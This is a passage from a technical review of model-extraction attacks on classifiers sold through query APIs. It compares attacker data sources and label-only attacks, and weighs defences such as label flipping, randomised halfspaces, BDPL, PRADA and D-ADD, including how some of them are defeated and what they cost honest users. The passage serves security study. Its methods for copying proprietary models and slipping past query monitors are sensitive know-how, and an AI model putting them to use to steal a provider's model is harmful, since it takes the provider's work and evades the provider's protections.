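Seed data sampled at random from the inputs that the victim's customers send are unlikely to miss a large region. If a region holds a share m of those inputs, n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − m)^n. For the missing 5% in the example, this is about 8% with 50 samples and 0.6% with 100. Smaller regions are easier to miss, but missing one causes fewer errors. Data from a different distribution can miss a large region at any sample size. For example, a seed set from hospitals that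 treat only adults contains no children, even if children make up half of the patients on whom the victim's customers use the model.

Atli and colleagues saw something similar when they copied a CIFAR-10 classifier by querying it with ImageNet photographs. The copy reached 82% of the victim's accuracy on horses and 88% on deer, compared with 92% to 97% on the other eight classes. The victim had labeled relatively few of the photographs as horses or deer. The two animals also look alike, which may explain part of the gap. Atli and colleagues suggest that a realistic attacker would add images for underrepresented classes.

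### Experiments with different image sources

Orekondy and colleagues kept four victims fixed and changed the images the attacker sent. Every victim and copy was a ResNet-34, a common image-classification network, and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. For each query, the victim returned its probabilities for all classes. The table gives accuracy on the victim's test images. "All sources" is a pool of 2.2 million images that combines ImageNet, OpenImages and the training sets of all four victims. Copies in the last five rows used 60,000 queries.

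| Images queried | Objects, 256 classes | Birds, 200 classes | Indoor scenes, 67 classes | Retina scans, 5 classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (the victim itself) | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| Victim's training images | 82.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| All sources, random | 76.6% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet, random | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| OpenImages, random | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
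| All sources, adaptive | 82.7% | 74.7% | 76.3% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet, adaptive | 76.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 44.6% |

The victim's training images produced better copies than random ImageNet images did, by 2.3 to 7.9 percentage points. The advantage per query was even larger, because there were fewer training images. For the bird classifier, about 6,000 training images did slightly better than 60,000 random ImageNet images. The other victims had between about 14,000 and 34,000 training images.

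These results don't show that the attacker needs the original images, because Orekondy and colleagues did not test fresh images from the same distribution. Relevant images may have helped simply because they showed birds or retinas. They also measured accuracy rather than agreement with the victim. The object copy that scored 82.6% was more accurate than the victim, so the two must have disagreed on at least 3.8% of test images.

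Random selection from all sources did little better than ImageNet alone, although the pool included every training image. Bird images made up only about 0.3% of the pool, so 60,000 random queries would include roughly 160 of them. The adaptive attacker did much better by using the category labels attached to the pool's images. It tracked which categories the victim answered confidently and queried those more often. On birds, it needed 10,000 queries to match the accuracy of 60,000 random ones. Orekondy and colleagues report that the adaptive strategy improved accuracy for every victim, but accuracy on retina scans was lower in both rows above.

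They also tried rewarding categories for which the victim's outputs were uncertain, which is closer to near-boundary selection. In the combined pool, this worked less well than rewarding confidence, because uncertain outputs often came from irrelevant images. A bird classifier's output may be uncertain for a photograph of a sofa, but that output gives little information about how the classifier separates two kinds of sparrow. Near-boundary selection therefore seems to depend on a pool that already consists mostly of relevant inputs.

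Orekondy and colleagues also reduced the overlap between the pool and the object classifier's training images to a tenth, and the adaptive copy's performance fell by at most 3%. This is further evidence that an attacker can do without most of the original images when the pool contains many similar ones.

### When the victim returns only labels

Atli and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet images and five victims. With full probabilities, the copies reached between 75% and 97% of the victims' accuracy. The researchers then compared attackers who received probabilities with attackers who received only labels. In this comparison, the copies trained on probabilities were less accurate than in the first experiment for four victims and more accurate for the retina victim, so the set-up may have been different.

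| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy, probabilities | Copy, labels only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Objects, 256 classes | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds, 200 classes | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Retina scans, 5 classes | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The low score for birds shows how much an attack with irrelevant images can depend on probabilities. Only two of the 200 bird species have a matching class in ImageNet. For a photograph of a truck, the victim's probabilities show which birds it resembles most and by how much, while a label names only one species. New bird photographs would probably help a lot, but neither group tested relevant images with labels only.

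The two groups disagree about the size of the loss. On objects, Orekondy and colleagues found that copies trained on labels kept 76% to 84% of the original performance, while Atli and colleagues' figures imply about 61%. Atli and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the number of classes and describe it as low or zero for the last three victims. But the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 percentage points with only ten classes, while the traffic-sign copy lost less than one point with 43 classes, so other factors must matter too.

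A large collection of unsuitable images can be almost useless. When Atli and colleagues attacked the other four victims with retina scans instead of ImageNet photographs, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy. Retina scans look much alike, so the victims' outputs probably varied little. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's domain therefore does better with varied images than with many images of one kind.

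### Which attackers have suitable data

Atli and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume attackers lack relevant data, because public research data sets, search engines and data vendors provide large amounts of unlabelled data "from any domain". They conclude that an attacker with data from the victim's distribution would be very effective, but they did not test this. *D-ADD* says that attackers typically have little or no access to a victim's proprietary training data. These positions are compatible, because a company can keep its own photographs of dogs secret while other photographs of dogs remain easy to find. *How to Steer Your Adversary* says that similar data may be easy to collect for some models and hard for others.

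Some experiments give the attacker fresh samples. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) splits each data set into 60% for training the victim, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. The attacker never sees a training point but has a third as many examples as the victim's developer, all from the same source. This setup clearly shows that extraction doesn't require the original training data, but it favors the attacker, because data from another company or hospital would differ at least slightly from the victim's.

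Public data were enough for Orekondy and colleagues to copy a commercial service that recognised facial characteristics. The service returned no information for images without faces, so they used two public collections of faces. For about $30 in queries, their copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance. The copies trained on the smaller and more varied collection (98,000 faces, against 220,000) reached 82% on test images from each collection.

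Some medical data are public. The retina scans came from a Kaggle competition that released about 35,000 images with clinicians' grades. An attacker copying a hospital's retina classifier could use them as both a pool and a seed set. However, the hospital's cameras and patients might be different, and rare diseases may have no comparable collection. General photographs were a poor substitute. In Orekondy and colleagues' experiment and Atli and colleagues' first experiment, copies trained on random ImageNet images kept a smaller share of the victim's accuracy on retina scans than on any other task.

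Financial models vary in the same way. Vendors sell plenty of market data, but records of individual customers' payments are presumably much harder to obtain. The most likely attacker with such records is another bank or payment company, whose customers' payments would be fresh samples from a similar but not identical distribution. It would probably also have labelled examples of fraud.

An attacker may need less private data to copy a fine-tuned model, because the attacker can often start from the same public base model. All the victims in the two tables were fine-tuned from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues also attacked two smaller victims trained from scratch. The copy of the traffic-sign classifier reached 54.5% accuracy, compared with the victim's 91.5%, and the CIFAR-10 copy reached 61.4%, compared with 84.5%. Copies of the fine-tuned versions reached 94.8% and 88.2%.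 The victims also differed in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared base. The attacker doesn't seem to need the same base, since copies of the fine-tuned victims still reached 90.1% and 82.9% when they were built on VGG16, another public network.

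## Defences that perturb labels or inspect queries

A company can make its model harder to copy by returning some wrong labels or by inspecting the queries it receives for signs of extraction. Wrong labels can especially harm an attacker whose queries lie very close to the decision boundary, and inspection works best against synthetic queries. Both defences therefore seem less effective against an attacker who queries real instances, although most of the evidence for this is indirect.

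### Flipping labels at a constant rate

Suppose the server flips each two-class label with probability ρ, whatever the input. If it makes a fresh random choice for every answer, an attacker can send the same input several times and take the majority label. With ρ = 0.1, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Suppose a query-synthesis learner needs q correct labels to reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ. The attacker runs this learner but sends each of its queries r times, where

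r = 8 ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)².

A Chernoff bound limits how far the average of many independent answers is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that each majority is wrong with probability at most δ/q, so the probability that at least one of the q majorities is wrong is at most δ. The learner also fails with probability at most δ, so the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using rq queries. The flip probability can vary between inputs, as long as it never exceeds some ρ below one half.

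The bound is very cautious. For the 900-query attack on the 64-feature digits classifier, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05 give an r of about 1,960, so the whole attack would take about 1.8 million queries and cost $176 at Amazon's price. A version of dimension coupling handles noise more efficiently if the attacker knows the flip rate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used it with ρ = 0.4 on the same classifier and reached a geometric error of 0.0001 in 36,546 queries.

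That attack cost $3.65, about 40 times as much as without noise. But the defence would also give honest customers the wrong label 40% of the time, making the service almost worthless to them.

### Drawing a new halfspace for each answer

A better defence concentrates the wrong labels near the boundary, where attackers send most of their queries and customers may send few. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed such a defence in *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (2014), a year before they published their spectral method. The server learns a Gaussian distribution over normal vectors, with mean μ and covariance Σ, instead of training one halfspace. For each query x, it draws a new vector w and returns sign(⟨w, x⟩). The training procedure chooses μ and Σ so that the drawn vectors classify ordinary data accurately.

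The score ⟨w, x⟩ has mean ⟨μ, x⟩ and standard deviation s = √(xᵀΣx). The answer therefore differs from that of the average halfspace with probability

Φ(−|⟨μ, x⟩|/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If μ has length 1, |⟨μ, x⟩| is the distance of x from the boundary. The flip probability is 50% on the boundary, 16% at a distance of s and only 0.13% at 3s.

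According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, accuracy did not drop notably in the original tests on 15 data sets. Active learners typically ended with a geometric error about ten times as large as when the server used a fixed halfspace, with or without independent noise.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then tested the defence against dimension coupling. For each query the algorithm generated, they drew 1,000 halfspaces and counted how many disagreed with the original classifier. The average flip rate was close to one half, because the algorithm places most of its queries very near the boundary. They concluded that neither majority voting nor standard dimension coupling could extract the model.

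The formula implies that precise searches need many more queries. Close to the boundary, 1 − 2ρ is approximately 0.8m/s, where m is the query's distance from the boundary. The number of repetitions needed for a reliable majority vote is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so it grows as (s/m)². Moving ten times closer therefore takes about a hundred times as many repetitions per query. Without noise, a binary search gets ten times closer with three or four more queries in total.

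Some measured flip rates were slightly above one half, so a majority vote would give the wrong label. This can't happen if the distribution is centred exactly on the original classifier, so probably either the centre was slightly off or 1,000 draws were too few to measure the rate exactly.

### Averaging over random points

The same defence fails against a much simpler learner, which doesn't look for the boundary at all. The attacker queries n random points of length 1, spread evenly in all directions, and calculates

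v = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

where yᵢ is the returned label, +1 or −1. The direction of v is the estimate of the victim's normal vector. In directions at right angles to μ, positive and negative contributions cancel on average. In the direction of μ they don't cancel, because each label is right more often than it is wrong.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed is at most of the order

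(d/ε²) · max(1, dσ²) · log(d/δ),

where σ is the standard deviation of w in each direction. The length of v also indicates how noisy the labels are, so the attacker can tell when it has badly underestimated σ.

In their experiments, the method needed at most about 10,000 queries ($1 at Amazon's price) for a geometric error of 0.1, and about 10 million ($1,000) for an error of 0.001. Without the defence, the 900-query attack on the digits classifier reached an even smaller error, 0.0001, for nine cents. The defence therefore makes a very precise copy more than 10,000 times as expensive. But a copy with a geometric error of 0.1 still costs only $1, and it disagrees with the original on only about 3% of inputs if the data are spread evenly in all directions.

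More generally, noisy labels can reduce the benefit of choosing queries. Suppose the best model in the attacker's class disagrees with a share ν of the labels, and the attacker accepts an additional error of ε. In the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors, a passive learner needs on the order of (ν + ε)d/ε² labels and an active learner needs at least on the order of ν²d/ε². The VC dimension d measures how flexible the class is, and equals the number of features for halfspaces through the origin. For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these are 1,100d and 100d. Active learning may still need about nine-tenths fewer labels, but with noisy labels the number grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

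### What real instances would change

Nearest-instance selection usually moves a query away from the boundary, by at most the distance between the synthetic point and the real instance. Labels for real instances should therefore be less noisy under the 2014 defence, but also less informative. This is an inference from the formula, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not test it.

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose the attacker already knows the direction of the boundary and the noise level s, and only needs to find the boundary's position. If every query lies at a distance t from the boundary, standard statistical theory says that the number of answers needed for a given precision is proportional to

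Φ(t/s) Φ(−t/s) / φ(t/s)²,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The table compares this number with the number needed when every query is exactly on the boundary.

| Distance from boundary | Flip probability | Answers needed, relative to boundary queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| s | 16% | 1.5 |
| 2s | 2.3% | 4.9 |
| 3s | 0.13% | 44 |

Queries on the boundary are the most informative, even though both labels are equally likely there, because a small shift in the boundary changes the label probabilities most at that point. Querying at a distance s from the boundary requires only about 50% more answers to locate it equally well. At 3s the labels are almost always right, but the attacker learns little from them because nearly all of them were predictable.

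The defence should therefore reduce the advantage of de novo synthesis over nearest-instance selection, because an attacker gains little from querying much closer to the boundary than s. Real instances might even do better if the attacker's training method treats every label as correct, since labels near the boundary would harm such training most. In a sparse pool, however, the nearest instance could be several times s from the boundary, where its label would be clean but nearly useless.

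### Perturbing only a zone around the boundary

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, restrict the noise to inputs within a chosen distance Δ of the boundary. The server can't calculate this distance exactly for most models, so it raises and lowers each feature by Δ in turn and checks whether the label ever changes. If it does, the server keeps the true label with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2η) − 1) / (2 + 2e^η)

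and flips it otherwise. Here η controls the amount of privacy. The server flips 16% of labels in the zone when η = 1 and 39% when η = 0.1. The formula limits what an attacker can infer from two returned labels. The odds that the two true labels match, rather than differ, always stay between e^(−η) and e^η.

The server also stores each answer and returns it whenever the same input is queried again, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and taking a majority vote. Zheng and colleagues' claim that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone, however many queries they make, seems too strong. Their definition covers only two answers at a time, and the flips at different inputs are independent, so an attacker can still accumulate evidence over many inputs. The tree-learning algorithms of Awasthi and colleagues rely on a similar fact to tolerate wrong answers that never change.

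The test for nearness needs two extra predictions per feature, or 226 for the 113-feature mushroom data that Zheng and colleagues used. It is exact if distance is the sum of the changes to all features, but with straight-line distance it can miss inputs inside the zone. For example, if a halfspace gives all 113 features equal weight, changing one feature by Δ moves an input only about Δ/11 towards the boundary, so the test would miss most of the zone.

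### Inspecting the distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) looks for unusual patterns in each client's queries and does not change the labels. For every new query, its detector finds the closest earlier query that received the same label and records the distance to it. To save memory, the detector compares new queries only with a stored subset of earlier ones. This subset took up to about 2 MB for a client who sent 6,000 digits and about 30 MB for one who sent 6,000 traffic signs.

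Once the detector has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W. This number lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the distances follow a normal distribution. If W falls below a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Distances between random points in a bounded space are approximately normally distributed, and Juuti and colleagues expected the same of distances between honest queries. But in many attacks, the rule for synthesizing queries fixes these distances. When Papernot and colleagues' method changes every pixel of a d-pixel image by λ, the new image is λ√d from the old one. For a 784-pixel digit and λ = 0.1, this distance is 2.8, unless some pixels reach the limits of their range. Because the same distance recurs, the distances form a spike instead of a bell curve.

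With thresholds that caused no false alarms, PRADA detected this attack after 120 queries to a digit classifier and 430 to a traffic-sign classifier. The first 100 and 430 queries were unmodified seeds, so PRADA detected the attack almost as soon as the synthetic queries began. Tramèr and colleagues' line-search attack went undetected for longer, 5,560 and 5,020 queries, because it started with 5,000 random ones. With the same threshold, PRADA missed one of the four attacks on the traffic-sign classifier.

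Bisection and local membership queries should also stand out to a detector of this type, although Juuti and colleagues did not test either in the form that Wang and colleagues or Awasthi and colleagues use. Each bisection step is half as long as the previous one, and flipping one binary feature always produces an input at distance 1 from the original. Nearest-instance selection should be harder to detect because the distances between its queries depend on the pool rather than on a fixed step size.

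The closest test of this point is in *D-ADD*, which applied PRADA to attacks that used real images. One attack queried an MNIST classifier with pictures of clothing, and another a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. W was only slightly lower than for honest clients, and the distributions of distances looked similar. However, these attacks did not select images near the boundary. Nearest-instance selection might choose images that resemble each other more than usual, which could make it easier to detect.

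### Later detectors

D-ADD's own detector measures how much an account's recent queries differ from the victim's training data. For each class, the server stores the mean and covariance of the features that the victim network computes for the training images. It compares them with the features of the account's recent queries and returns random labels if the difference is too large.

This approach assumes that honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's queries do. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who queries a digit classifier with pictures of clothing, but not for one with fresh samples from the victim's domain. D-ADD excludes attackers who have enough such samples, on the grounds that they could train a comparable model without extraction. That argument doesn't cover an attacker who has many unlabelled samples and may need the victim to label them.

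*Model-Guardian* (2025) reports detecting more than 97% of malicious query sequences, with a false-positive rate below 2%. Its tests used attacks that generate images without real data, so they don't show how well the defence would detect queries chosen by nearest-instance selection.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies PRADA's idea to language model services. The detector compares each batch of incoming queries with a record of ordinary ones and treats a suspicious batch as a mixture of honest and malicious queries. It is designed to detect as many attacks as possible at a fixed false-alarm rate. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes balancing detection against false alarms as a common difficulty for query monitoring, and finds that detectors such as PRADA work best against large sets of structured queries.

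No detector that sees only queries can distinguish an attack from ordinary traffic if the attack's queries have the same statistical distribution, as *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) explains.

### The cost to honest users

When attacks are rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one query sequence in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and a detector catches 97% of attacks but flags 2% of sequences from honest users. Among a million sequences, it would flag 970 attacks and 19,980 honest users' sequences, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

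Some honest customers are much more likely than others to trigger an alarm. Juuti and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that sends 30 pictures of each road sign as it approaches. Pictures of the same sign are close together, while pictures of different signs are far apart, so the distances don't follow a normal distribution. Raising PRADA's threshold enough to catch the attack it had missed also caused many false alarms for this car. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every service.

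The harm from a false alarm depends on how the server responds. If it returns random labels, as D-ADD does, an honest customer of a ten-class service gets the right label only about 10% of the time. According to *Model-Guardian*, its altered outputs preserve the relationships between the class probabilities, so a customer flagged by mistake still gets the correct top label. However, D-ADD points out that defences that preserve the top label offer almost no protection against an attacker who uses only labels.

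Adding noise to labels near the boundary raises no alarms, but it affects the customers whose cases are hardest to decide. Zheng and colleagues expect most honest queries to be far from the boundary. If 5% are close to it and the server flips 39% of their labels, about 2% of all answers change. But a patient with borderline test results would have a 39% chance of getting a flipped label, which makes the answer little better than a coin toss.

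Accuracy may fall by less than the flip rate, because classifiers often make mistakes near their boundaries anyway. If the victim classifies 60% of borderline patients correctly, flipping 39% of its answers reduces this to about 52%. Consistency may suffer more. With the 2014 defence, a customer at a distance s from the boundary who asks twice would get two different answers 27% of the time. Storing the first answer would prevent this, but the customer would then keep getting whichever label the server drew first.

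For image classifiers, the affected group could be much larger, because most natural images seem to lie close to the boundary. A zone wide enough to hinder an attacker might therefore contain most of the images that honest customers send. Zheng and colleagues' two data sets, on mushrooms and incomes, can't show whether this happens with images.
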